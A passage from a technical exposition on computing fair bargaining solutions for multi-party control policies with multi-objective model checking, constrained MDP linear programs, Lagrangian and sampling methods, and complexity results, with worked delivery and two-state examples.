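More recent tests also show that the number of objectives can affect running time more than the size of the model. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, ran Storm on a benchmark in which an agent chooses a path down a tree to reach fruit with different nutrients. Storm computed the frontier in one second with two objectives and 2,560 states, but had not finished after an hour with six objectives and only 317 states.

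Achievability queries scale further because they don't require computing the whole frontier. In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking...*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared Storm and PRISM with their own tool, MOPMC, which runs value iteration on a graphics processor. On a model with 1.9 million states, Storm took 21 seconds, PRISM 96 and MOPMC 16. On a model built to test many objectives, Storm took 0.8 seconds with six objectives, 25 with eight and 151 with nine, and exceeded the 1,000-second limit with ten. PRISM handled 100 objectives in 50 seconds and MOPMC in about two.

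PRISM did worse on the team-formation model with 907,993 states, where it ran out of time even with two objectives. Forejt and colleagues answered a two-objective query on a model with the same name and size in under six seconds in 2012, so the difference may come from the set-up, such as time spent building the model, rather than the algorithm.

Su and colleagues also add a **convex query**, which sets hard limits on every score and minimizes a convex function of the scores within those limits. Their example is a simulated car that switches between a learned controller and simpler rule-based ones when the learned controller responds late. One set of thresholds for controller cost, time to collision, distance to the car ahead and lane departures was unachievable, so the tool found the mixture of settings that came closest by squared error. This mixture met the cost threshold of 1.9 exactly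 but had a lane-departure probability of 0.172, above the requested 0.169. The squared error combines a cost of around 2 with probabilities well below 1, so the result depends on the units, as the egalitarian solution does.

A convex query comes close to computing a bargaining solution directly. The Nash solution minimizes $-\sum_i \log g_i$, which is convex. However, this function is infinite when any gain $g_i$ is zero, and the guarantee proved by Su and colleagues assumes a function that is smooth everywhere. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm runs until its bounds meet, but they capped it at 200 rounds, and several of the larger tests reached the cap.

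### Long-run averages and the exact frontier

If a delivery service runs with no planned end, its total reward grows without limit, so the natural score is the average reward per step. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the frontier exactly for this case. It assumes that the model is unichain, which means that under any policy that depends only on the current state, the system ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it starts.

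Each corner of the frontier is then a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. In the earlier world with 20 states and three actions, each corner has at most $20 \times (3-1) = 40$ neighbours among the billions of deterministic policies. A program that has found one corner can therefore search 40 candidates for the next one.

A policy can reach the points between two neighbouring corners by randomizing only in the state $k$ where they differ. Let $\nu_1(k)$ and $\nu_2(k)$ be the shares of time that the two policies spend in $k$. To get a share $b$ of the first policy's scores and $1-b$ of the second's, the mixed policy should take the first policy's action in $k$ with probability

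$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1(k)}{b\,\nu_1(k) + (1-b)\,\nu_2(k)}$$

Suppose the first policy is in that state 20% of the time and the second is in it 40% of the time. An exact halfway compromise then takes the first policy's action there with probability 1/3, not 1/2.

Luo and Pappas apply the result to a sensor that must balance tracking accuracy against how often it transmits. Every corner is a threshold policy, which transmits once enough time has passed since the last successful update, so the program can step through the thresholds in order without solving a decision process. In one setting, a single corner was optimal for every weight on transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying many weights in that range would have found the same policy each time. Forejt and colleagues' choice of weights avoids most of this repetition.

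The frontier can still have too many corners to list. The unichain assumption also excludes some important decisions. For example, if the operator must permanently choose which of two districts to serve, the system can end up in either of two separate sets of states, so the theorem does not apply.

### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true values gradually, so the program needs a rule for stopping. In Forejt and colleagues' algorithm, the iteration stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold, which was one millionth in their experiments. However, a small change does not prove that a value is close to the true one.

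Suppose that at every step a vehicle has a 1-in-2-million chance of crashing and the same chance of retiring safely. The probability that it eventually crashes is 1/2. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and raises it to 1 in 2 million after one round. That change is below the stopping threshold, so the program stops and reports 1 in 2 million as the crash probability. Residents who had set a limit of one in a thousand would receive a policy that appears to meet it but exceeds it by a factor of 500.

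The error can also affect the frontier. If the program underestimates the best weighted score, it draws the outer line too close and may rule out an achievable compromise. Sound methods run a second iteration that starts above the true value and comes down, and they stop only when the two estimates are close. End components, where the system can loop for ever, need special treatment because they may keep the upper estimate from coming down.

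These errors occur in current software. D'Argenio and colleagues report that multi-objective tools give inconsistent results on models where a policy can loop forever, and they excluded such models from their own method. They computed some of their reference frontiers with a new, sound implementation in another model checker, mcsta. Before relying on a limit, parties should ask which stopping rule the program used.

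### Too many states, and sampling as a way round them

Each component added to a system multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. Ten vehicles that can each be in 20 places have $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, joint positions, before the product construction adds any automata. In D'Argenio and colleagues' tests, on a machine with 128 GB of memory, the largest model whose two-objective frontier was computed within an hour had 28 million states and took 52 minutes. Expected welfare would require running totals for five parties, which could take even the small 20-state world far beyond 28 million states.

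D'Argenio and colleagues avoid storing the states by simulating randomly chosen policies. They identify each policy by a 32-bit number. Whenever a simulated run reaches a state with several actions, the program feeds the policy's number and the state into a hash function, which scrambles them into a number that determines the action. The same policy therefore always takes the same action in the same state, without the program storing a table of choices. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, more than the 3.5 billion deterministic policies of the 20-state world but fewer than the 10.5 billion of a 21-state world.

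The program estimates each party's score by averaging many runs and puts a margin of error around it. Taking the pessimistic end of every margin gives an inner bound on the frontier that holds at a chosen confidence level (90% in the experiments). An outer bound is impossible in finite time because the program may not have sampled the best policy.

| Benchmark | Objectives | States | Exact tool | Sampling | Error factor |
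|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s to 8.4 min | 1.00 to 1.42 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 409,000 | 7.6 s | 5.7 to 13 s | 6.84 to 20.3 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5 to 28 s | 1.71 to 3.08 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8 to 28 s | 43.5 to 117 |
| Fruit tree | 2 | about 2.7 billion | over 1 hour | 2.7 to 11 s | unknown |

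The error factor is how much one would have to scale the sampled frontier to cover the true one, so 1 is perfect. The ranges cover different versions of the algorithm and its settings. Sampling was usually fast, but it hit its ten-minute limit on two other benchmarks. An exact tool solved one of these, which had only 3,460 states, in 0.1 seconds. Sampling's accuracy depends on how common good policies are. In the fruit tree, most policies are close to Pareto-optimal, so a few thousand samples are enough. Testing many policies with few runs each usually worked better than testing fewer policies thoroughly.

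In a negotiation, sampling can therefore show with a stated confidence that a proposed compromise is achievable, but it can't show that no better one exists. The computed frontier can also depend on the random seed. D'Argenio and colleagues ran every experiment with three seeds, and in one of their driving models, changing only the seed produced significantly different frontiers. Whoever picks the seed can therefore influence which compromises the parties consider. This is a good reason to draw it from a public source, as davidad proposed for the bargaining solver.

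## Solving for a single policy by linear and convex programming

Parties who have already agreed on a bargaining rule need only one policy rather than the whole frontier, and a single optimization can find it. Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* describes the underlying idea as recasting a process that unfolds over time as a static convex program. Its variables are how often the system takes each action in each state, rather than which action it takes at each moment. Because the program is convex, any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

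### Occupancy measures

An **occupancy measure** records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a run with a fixed end, it is a list of probabilities, one for each step $t$, state $s$ and action $a$:

$$q_t(s,a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Many lists of numbers do not belong to any policy. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, a list of non-negative numbers belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies the **flow constraints**:

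$$\sum_a q_0(s,a) = \rho(s), \qquad \sum_a q_{t+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} q_t(s',a')\, P(s \mid s',a')$$

The second equation says that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having just arrived there. These constraints are linear, so the valid occupancy measures form a convex polytope. Each party's score is linear too, because the rewards are fixed numbers:

$$V_i = \sum_t \sum_{s,a} q_t(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$$

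Once the program has found the best $q$, division turns it back into a policy:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{q_t(s,a)}{\sum_b q_t(s,b)}$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches that state at that step and can do anything there. In a world with 20 states, three actions and 50 steps, the program has 3,000 unknowns and 1,000 equations, which is small for modern solvers.

The recovered policy depends only on the current state and the time, but such memoryless policies can achieve any average scores that policies with memory can. Given any policy with memory, we can compute its occupancy measure and recover a memoryless policy from it. Both policies have the same distribution over starting states. If they have the same distribution over states at one step, they also take each action in each state with the same probability, so they have the same distribution over states at the next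 step. Every party therefore gets the same average score under both. This argument does not cover expected welfare, which depends on how rewards combine within each run.

### Adding each party's limits

A Markov decision process with limits on some of its averages is a **constrained MDP**. Suppose party $j$ wants to limit some quantity, such as the number of collisions, and $c_j(s,a)$ is the amount that each action adds to it. If $b_j$ is the most the party will accept on average, its limit adds one inequality to the program:

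$$\max_q \sum_t \sum_{s,a} q_t(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_t \sum_{s,a} q_t(s,a)\, c_j(s,a) \le b_j \ \text{ for all } j$$

The flow constraints still apply. The reward $r$ can be one party's reward or a weighted sum of the parties' rewards. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) takes this linear program from Altman (1999) and explains that it suits the problem because the best policy may have to randomize when there are limits.

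Without limits, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope and the corners are deterministic policies. A limit can exclude the best corner and create new corners partway along the edges, where the policy is a mixture of deterministic policies. With $k$ limits, some optimal policy mixes at most $k+1$ deterministic policies.

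When the score is a long-run average, the policy does not need to track time either. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states the standard result that, for unichain models, the stationary randomized policy recovered from the linear program is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* proves that stationary randomized policies also suffice for total costs with no deadline.

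### Adding the bargaining rule

The parties' bargaining rule replaces the objective. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write out the programs for the Nash and egalitarian rules with a disagreement point of zero. With a general disagreement point $d$, the Nash program is

$$\max_q \sum_i \log\big(V_i(q) - d_i\big)$$

This is concave because each $V_i$ is linear in $q$ and the logarithm is concave. The egalitarian program adds one unknown, $t$, and stays linear:

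$$\max_{q,\,t}\ t \quad \text{such that} \quad V_i(q) - d_i \ge t \ \text{ for all } i$$

To compute the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the analyst first solves one linear program per party to find that party's best possible gain $m_i$, then maximizes $t$ subject to $V_i(q) - d_i = t\, m_i$. The Nash program usually takes longer to solve than a linear program of the same size.

The egalitarian program can return a policy that is not Pareto-optimal. In Mandal and Gan's example, one action gives both parties 1 per step, and another gives the first party 1 and the second party 2. The smallest score is 1 for both actions, so a solver may return the first, even though the second party does better under the other. A second program can correct this by holding the smallest gain at its best value and maximizing the sum of the gains.

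The program also depends on when the analyst applies the welfare function. Hall and colleagues show that applying it to each step's rewards separately gives a linear program under every rule, because the analyst can compute the welfare of each state and action in advance. Maximizing expected welfare over a whole run also gives a linear program, but only after the analyst adds the running totals to the state, which makes the program larger.

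### A two-state example

Suppose a machine runs indefinitely. In state 1 it can "serve", which gives party A a reward of 1 and moves the machine to state 2, or "wait", which gives party B a reward of 1 and keeps the machine in state 1. State 2 gives no reward and returns the machine to state 1. If the parties fail to agree, both get 0.

For long-run averages, the occupancy measure gives the share of time spent on each state and action. As Alamdari and colleagues define it, the shares must add up to 1 and the flow into each state must equal the flow out (they use the same polytope for voting rules based on volume). Let $x$ be the share of time spent serving and $y$ the share spent waiting. Every act of serving leads to one visit to state 2, so the share of time in state 2 is also $x$, and the constraints reduce to

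$$2x + y = 1$$

A's score is $x$ and B's score is $y$. The Nash solution maximizes $xy = x(1-2x)$, whose derivative $1-4x$ is zero at $x = 1/4$, so $y = 1/2$. The egalitarian solution sets $x = y = 1/3$. The probability of serving in state 1 is $x/(x+y)$.

| Solution | Probability of serving | A's score | B's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
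| Egalitarian | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Always serve | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same as the Nash solution in this case, since each party gets half of its best possible score.

The example also shows why the program uses frequencies as variables rather than action probabilities. If the machine serves with probability $p$, A's score is $p/(1+p)$, which is not linear in $p$. Halving $p$ from 1 to 1/2 lowers the score only from 1/2 to 1/3. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the constrained problem is in general non-convex when written in terms of the policy, so a search over action probabilities could stop at a local optimum.

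Now suppose B insists on at least 0.6. The Nash program then gives $y = 0.6$ and $x = 0.2$, and the machine serves with probability 1/4. If A also insists on at least 0.3, no policy meets both demands, because they require $2x + y$ to be at least $2 \times 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2$ and every policy satisfies $2x + y = 1$.

Mandal and Gan derive a useful inequality from the Nash program. If $q^*$ is the Nash solution and the disagreement point is zero, every other valid $q$ satisfies

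$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{V_i(q)}{V_i(q^*)} \le n$$

No single term can exceed $n$, so the Nash solution gives each party at least $1/n$ of what it would get under any other policy, including the egalitarian one. In the example, the sum is $4x + 2y$, which equals 2 for every policy.

So an analyst cannot simply give the machine a reward of 4 for each point to A and 2 for each point to B and let it maximize the total, because every policy would then be optimal, including always waiting, which leaves A with nothing. Changing the ratio of these rewards makes one of the two extreme policies the only optimum. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) proves more generally that for some concave objectives, no single reward function has the same optimal policies.

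### Systems that can settle in separate places

If the model is not unichain, the recovered policy may not achieve the scores in the program. Suppose A receives a reward of 1 for each step a vehicle stays in A's district, and B receives 1 for each step it stays in B's district. Moving between districts takes one step, which rewards neither. Staying in each district half the time satisfies the flow constraints for long-run averages. But the policy recovered from those frequencies never moves the vehicle, so if it starts in A's district, B receives no reward.

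One fix is for the vehicle to move rarely, and if it leaves each district with probability 1/1000 per step, each party gets 0.4995. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) uses the fact that the best constrained value does not depend on the starting state in models where every state is reachable from every other, because a finite detour at the beginning does not change a long-run average.

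Another repair is a lottery at the start that sends the vehicle to one district permanently. This meets a limit such as "at least 0.4 for B" on average, but if B loses the draw, it gets nothing and has a strong reason to reopen the deal. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) identifies a related problem. When limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle, which requires the rest of a plan to be optimal from whatever state the system has reached. Applying the limits to each run instead avoids this violation.

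### When the program is too large

The linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair, so large models can exhaust a computer's memory, as they did in Forejt and colleagues' tests. Larger problems need methods that don't construct the full linear program.

The convex query of Su and colleagues does this inside a model checker and keeps a guarantee. It builds inner and outer bounds on the achievable scores, as in the frontier method, but refines them only where the answer might be. In each round it finds the best point in the outer bound that meets the limits, then the nearest point in the inner bound, and uses the direction between the two as the next set of weights. If no point in the outer bound meets the limits, no policy does either. If the inner point meets the limits and is nearly as good as the outer one, the tool returns the inner point as a lottery over the policies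 found so far.

On a model with 1.9 million states, this took 92 seconds on a graphics processor, nearly six times as long as an achievability query. In the driving example, the simulated car left its lane about as often as the model predicted for the chosen mixture. The guarantee holds only for searches that finish before reaching the cap on rounds.

**Lagrangian methods** replace each limit with a penalty of $\lambda_j$ per unit of the limited quantity $c_j$. For fixed penalties, the learner faces an ordinary problem with a single reward, $r - \sum_j \lambda_j c_j$. After each round, the method raises the penalty for any limit that the policy broke and lowers it for any limit that the policy met with room to spare. This is a game between one player that chooses the policy and another that sets the penalties. Its solution is a saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing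 alone. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) derives the saddle point from the occupancy program, assuming that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) extends the game to any convex objective, including the Nash program.

In the two-state example, suppose the goal is to maximize A's score while B gets at least 0.6. The method gives the machine a reward of 1 for serving and $\lambda$ for waiting. If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the machine always serves, and if it is above 1/2, the machine always waits. At exactly 1/2, all policies tie. The learner therefore switches between always serving and always waiting, and may never produce the right policy in any single round, but the average over rounds is right. Always waiting in 60% of rounds and always serving in 40% gives A 0.2 and B 0.6.

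A user who deploys the last policy could therefore give B nothing. The safe choices are to average the occupancy measures, which again requires a large table, or to draw one of the past policies at random, which meets the limit only on average. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that adding a strictly convex penalty to the objective makes the constrained problem equivalent to an unconstrained one with a modified reward. The penalty breaks ties but moves the solution slightly. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) develops methods whose final policy converges. Even then, a run that stops after finitely many rounds meets the limits only approximately. If the policy is a neural network, there is also usually no proof that it is the best response to the Lagrange multipliers.

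**Approximate linear programs** shrink the program, for example by enforcing the flow constraints only for groups of states. The solver may then return frequencies that no policy can produce. If the two-state program requires only that the shares add up to 1, the solver can set $x = y = 1/2$ and give state 2 a share of 0. The reported value is 1/2 for each party, but the recovered policy serves with probability 1/2 and gives each party 1/3. Dropping constraints can only raise the reported optimum, so it is an upper bound on what policies can achieve.

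When states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, the analyst can round them to a grid. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives error bounds that shrink as the grid gets finer, if costs and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state.

Many control systems plan only a short way ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Hall and colleagues show that this can undo a fair plan. In their simulated power grid, the egalitarian plan gave one household no grid energy at first and compensated it later. If the controller replans after every step, it can postpone the compensation each time, and the household may never get any energy. In another test, the egalitarian controller's plans spread the burden across all households. In practice, it placed a larger burden on the household behind a restricted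 power line than a controller that minimized total cost did.

### When the parties do not know the model

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the system has to learn them while it acts. Mandal and Gan's algorithm keeps a range of plausible models. Before each run, it picks the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted welfare. It then follows that policy and narrows the range based on what it observes. Mandal and Gan measure the algorithm's performance by regret, the total welfare lost over $T$ runs compared with always using the best policy.

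The bounds below are for $n$ parties, $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1. They omit constant factors, and the upper bounds also omit logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Regret at most | Regret at least, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $n H^{n+1} S \sqrt{AT}$ | $n (H/2)^n \sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Egalitarian | $H^2 S \sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

All of these bounds grow with $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on average loss per run halves when the number of runs quadruples. The Nash bounds grow exponentially with the number of parties, but much of that growth comes from measuring welfare as a product. With 10 steps per run, going from two parties to five raises the factor $nH^{n+1}$ from 2,000 to 5 million. The largest possible product also rises, from 100 to 100,000, so the factor grows only from 20 to 50 times that maximum. If the best achievable product is far below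 the maximum, the factor is much larger relative to what the parties can achieve.

Mandal and Gan also give a Lagrangian algorithm for the egalitarian rule, with an upper bound on regret that is smaller by a factor of $H$. This bound uses a weaker measure of regret, which adds up each party's rewards over all runs before taking the smallest total. In the two-state example, always serving in two thirds of the runs and always waiting in the rest would count as perfect, although each run gives one party nothing. Neither algorithm's guarantee covers other limits, so a policy tried during learning may break them.

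### Checking a reported solution

A solver usually returns an occupancy measure and the scores computed from it. Those scores are correct only if the flow constraints hold, so the parties should recompute them from the policy that the system will run. This requires one pass forward from the starting probabilities for runs with a fixed end, or solving a set of linear equations for long-run averages.

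Suppose B requires at least 0.44 in the two-state example, and a solver returns $x = 0.30$ and $y = 0.45$. No policy has these frequencies, because $2x + y$ is 1.05 instead of 1, even though $y$ meets B's limit and the product of 0.135 exceeds the Nash solution's 0.125. The policy recovered from them serves with probability $0.30/0.75 = 0.4$. Its true frequencies are $x = 0.4/1.4 \approx 0.286$ and $y = 0.6/1.4 \approx 0.429$, so $y$ is below B's limit.

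Errors in practice are usually smaller, but they can still matter when limits are strict. Linear-programming solvers commonly treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than about one in a million. If residents demand a collision probability of at most one in a million, the solver could return a policy with about twice that probability. The analyst can rescale the constraint, tighten the limit before solving, or recompute the policy's collision probability in exact arithmetic.

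## How hard the three bargaining solutions are to compute

The difficulty depends mostly on whether the parties accept lotteries. If they do, the achievable value vectors form a convex set, and a computer can find all three bargaining solutions in time polynomial in the size of the model. If they insist on a deterministic policy, no known algorithm is efficient in every case, even with only two parties.

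### The delivery example, solved

Let $x$ be the operator's score and $y$ the residents' score. The disagreement point is (0, 0), so the scores are also their gains. With lotteries, the frontier runs along $y = 6 - x/3$ from Careful at (0, 6) to Balanced at (6, 4), then along $y = 10 - x$ to Fast at (10, 0).

The Nash solution maximizes $xy$. On the first segment, this product is $x(6 - x/3)$, whose slope, $6 - 2x/3$, is positive up to $x = 6$. On the second segment, it is $x(10 - x)$, whose slope, $10 - 2x$, is negative from $x = 6$ onwards. The product therefore peaks at the corner, so the Nash solution is Balanced, with no lottery.

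The egalitarian solution gives both sides equal gains, because at any other point on this frontier the side with the smaller gain could have more. Setting $y = x$ on the first segment gives $x = 6 - x/3$, so $x = 4.5$. The operator gets 6 from Balanced and nothing from Careful, so the lottery picks Balanced with probability $4.5/6 = 0.75$ and Careful with probability 0.25.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires each side's best possible gain, which is 10 for the operator and 6 for the residents. Each side gets the same fraction $t$ of its best gain, so $x = 10t$ and $y = 6t$. On the second segment this gives $6t = 10 - 10t$, so $t = 0.625$ and the point is (6.25, 3.75). The residents get 4 from Balanced and nothing from Fast, so Balanced has probability $3.75/4 = 0.9375$ and Fast has the remaining 0.0625.

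| Solution | Lottery | Scores | Product | Share of best gain (operator, residents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Balanced | (6, 4) | 24 | 60%, 67% |
| Egalitarian | 75% Balanced, 25% Careful | (4.5, 4.5) | 20.25 | 45%, 75% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 93.75% Balanced, 6.25% Fast | (6.25, 3.75) | 23.44 | 62.5%, 62.5% |

### The cost for many parties

With more parties, the analyst can't draw the frontier, but the occupancy programs still work. For $n$ parties, the egalitarian solution takes one linear program and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes $n+1$.

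Finding the Nash solution means solving a concave program that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) first tests whether any policy gives every party a positive gain, because otherwise that sum is undefined everywhere. The test is to solve the egalitarian program, and the parties can go ahead exactly when its optimal value is above zero. The ellipsoid algorithm can then find the Nash solution to any precision the parties ask for, in time polynomial in the number of digits.

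Skipping the test can cause trouble. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (Vazirani, 2010) describes wireless base stations that divide a channel's time among users. Qualcomm's chips maximized the sum of the logarithms of the users' data rates $v_i$ by taking small uphill steps. Later, users could set a minimum rate $c_i$, and the objective became $\sum_i \log(v_i - c_i)$. The method became unstable because each step divides by $v_i - c_i$, which can become tiny or negative during the run. An analyst who starts from the egalitarian solution at least begins with every gain positive.

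### When the Nash solution is an exact fraction

A linear program with rational data and a finite optimum always has a rational optimal solution, which a checker can verify without rounding, but a concave program may have no such solution. Vazirani calls a nonlinear convex program *rational* if, whenever its data are rational and its optimum is finite, it has a rational optimal solution that can be written in polynomially many bits.

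With two parties and linear constraints, the Nash program is always rational and can be solved with just a linear-programming solver. Along a straight edge of the frontier, $x + \alpha y = \beta$, the product is largest at $x = \beta/2$ and $y = \beta/(2\alpha)$. If that point lies on the edge, it is the solution. Otherwise the solution lies in that point's direction along the frontier, so a binary search over the slopes finds the right edge or corner. In the delivery example, the best point for the first edge, $x + 3y = 18$, is (9, 3), which is beyond Balanced. The best point for the second edge, $x + y = 10$, is (5, 5), which is beyond Balanced in the other direction, so the solution must be Balanced, the corner where the two edges meet.

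The method also works when the parties have agreed on unequal bargaining power, which is represented by exponents on their gains. If the operator had twice the other party's bargaining power, the program would maximize $x^2 y$, and the solution would move to about (6.67, 3.33).

Exactness can fail with three parties. Suppose one policy gives them gains of (1, 2, 0) and another gives (0, 1, 1). A lottery that picks the first policy with probability $p$ has the product

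$$p\,(1+p)\,(1-p) = p - p^3$$

which is largest at $p = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577. No fraction equals this number, so the computer has to return an approximation with a stated error.

Some bargaining problems have exact solutions for any number of parties. In the one Vazirani studied in 2010, agents redistribute divisible goods. At the optimum each good $j$ has a price $p_j$, and any agent $i$ who receives some of it satisfies

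$$v_i - c_i = \frac{u_{ij}}{p_j}$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the value of one unit of the good to that agent. Replacing $1/p_j$ with a new unknown makes the equation linear, and linear equations with rational data have rational solutions. The wireless channel fits this form, with time in each state of the channel as the goods. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) proves that most of its Nash bargaining programs for matching markets are rational too. In the redistribution problem, however, each unit of a good benefits one agent. A policy for delivery vehicles affects everyone on the street at once, as the policies in the three-party example do, so the parties cannot count on an exact answer.

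### Repairing solutions that are not Pareto-optimal

The Nash solution is always Pareto-optimal, because making one party better off without making another worse off would raise the product of their gains. The egalitarian rule maximizes only the smallest gain, so its solution can leave everyone else worse off than necessary, as in Mandal and Gan's example.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is safe for two parties when lotteries are available and both have something to gain, but with three parties it can select an outcome where nobody gains. Suppose a vehicle can serve district A, serve district B or stay in the depot, and its manufacturer earns a fee whenever it runs. The gains of A, B and the manufacturer under these options are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Each party's best possible gain is 1, so the rule requires equal gains. But the manufacturer's gain is always the sum of the other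 two, so all three are equal only if the vehicle stays in the depot. Requiring each party to get at least the share $t$, instead of exactly $t$, solves this case. The solution is then a fair coin flip between the districts, with expected gains of (0.5, 0.5, 1).

"At least" can still leave ties. Suppose three policies give gains of (2, 2, 2), (2, 6, 3) and (2, 3, 5). The first party gets 2 whatever happens, so all three policies are egalitarian solutions, and a solver may return the first. Maximizing the sum in a second program would select (2, 6, 3). A **lexicographic pass** applies the egalitarian idea again to the parties who can still gain:

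1. Maximize the smallest gain among the parties whose gains are not yet fixed.
2. For each of these parties, check whether its gain can rise above that level while the others stay at or above it. Fix the gain of every party for which it can't.
3. Repeat until every gain is fixed.

In the example, the first round fixes the first party at 2. The second round finds a lottery with a 40% chance of (2, 6, 3) and a 60% chance of (2, 3, 5), which gives (2, 4.2, 4.2). Each round fixes at least one party, because if every remaining party could rise separately, an equal lottery over those improvements would raise them all. The procedure therefore needs at most $n(n+3)/2$ linear programs, or 65 for ten parties. The result is Pareto-optimal, and the same rounds make the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution Pareto-optimal if the program compares shares instead of gains.

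### Using a planner that handles only one reward

Some policy spaces are too large for a linear program, but a computer can still find the best policy for a single reward. For example, a city has an enormous number of routes, but a shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best one for any fixed weighting of speed and noise. Computer scientists call such a subroutine an **oracle**. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* that an oracle for maximizing sums of utilities is enough to construct a lottery whose average scores are the full lexicographic solution.

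For the egalitarian solution alone, the multiplicative-weights method is a simple way to use the oracle. It starts with equal weights on the parties and queries the oracle for the policy with the highest weighted gain. It then lowers each party's weight by a factor that depends on how much that party gained, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and repeats. The result is a lottery that gives each round's policy the same probability.

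In the delivery example, the oracle returns Fast if the operator's weight is above 0.5, Careful if it is below 0.25, and Balanced in between. Careful raises the operator's weight three times as strongly as Balanced lowers it, because Careful favours the residents by 6 points and Balanced favours the operator by 2. The weight settles near 0.25, and the oracle returns Balanced in about three rounds out of four and Careful in the rest, the same proportions as in the egalitarian lottery.

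The method works because the egalitarian lottery is always available to the oracle, so no round's weighted gain can be below the best possible smallest gain. The updates also keep any party's average from falling far below the average weighted gain. With a suitable step size, the smallest gain is within a fraction $\delta$ of the range of possible gains after

$$\frac{\ln n}{2\delta^2}$$

calls to the oracle.

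| Parties | Error of 10% of the range | Error of 5% | Error of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 139 | 3,466 |
| 10 | 116 | 461 | 11,513 |
| 100 | 231 | 922 | 23,026 |

The amount of computation grows little with the number of parties but a lot with the precision required. For two parties, refining the frontier is usually better, since Forejt and colleagues needed at most 11 solves for a whole two-objective frontier.

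The same procedure computes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution once each party's gain is divided by that party's best gain. For the Nash solution, party $i$'s weight is $1/g_i$, where $g_i$ is its gain under the current lottery, and each round shifts some probability to the policy that the oracle returns. When the lottery picks Balanced with certainty, the weights are 1/6 and 1/4. The weighted sum of gains is then 2 for Balanced, 1.67 for Fast and 1.5 for Careful, so the oracle returns Balanced again and the search stops.

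The oracle may be approximate. Hartman and colleagues show that the lottery has the same approximation factor as the oracle, so an oracle that always reaches 90% of the best sum yields a lottery that is lexicographically optimal to within 90%. In a negotiation, the guarantee must apply to gains over the disagreement score, not to raw scores. If the best score is 100 and the disagreement score is 95, a policy that reaches 90% of the best score is worse than no deal.

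### Deterministic policies

Parties may refuse lotteries, perhaps because they don't want chance to decide matters such as where to build a hospital. Suppose a policy must assign several contracts in sequence to district A or district B, and each district demands at least half the total value. With lotteries, flipping a fair coin for each contract meets both demands on average. A deterministic policy can meet both only if the contracts can be divided into two groups of equal total value. Contracts worth 4, 3 and 3 can't be divided equally, and the closest division is 6 to 4.

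Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such an algorithm exists only if P equals NP, which was still an open question in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can always tell whether a deterministic policy meets two thresholds. The difficulty comes from large numbers. If all the values are small whole numbers, a program can solve the two-party case quickly by keeping a table of the totals it can reach.

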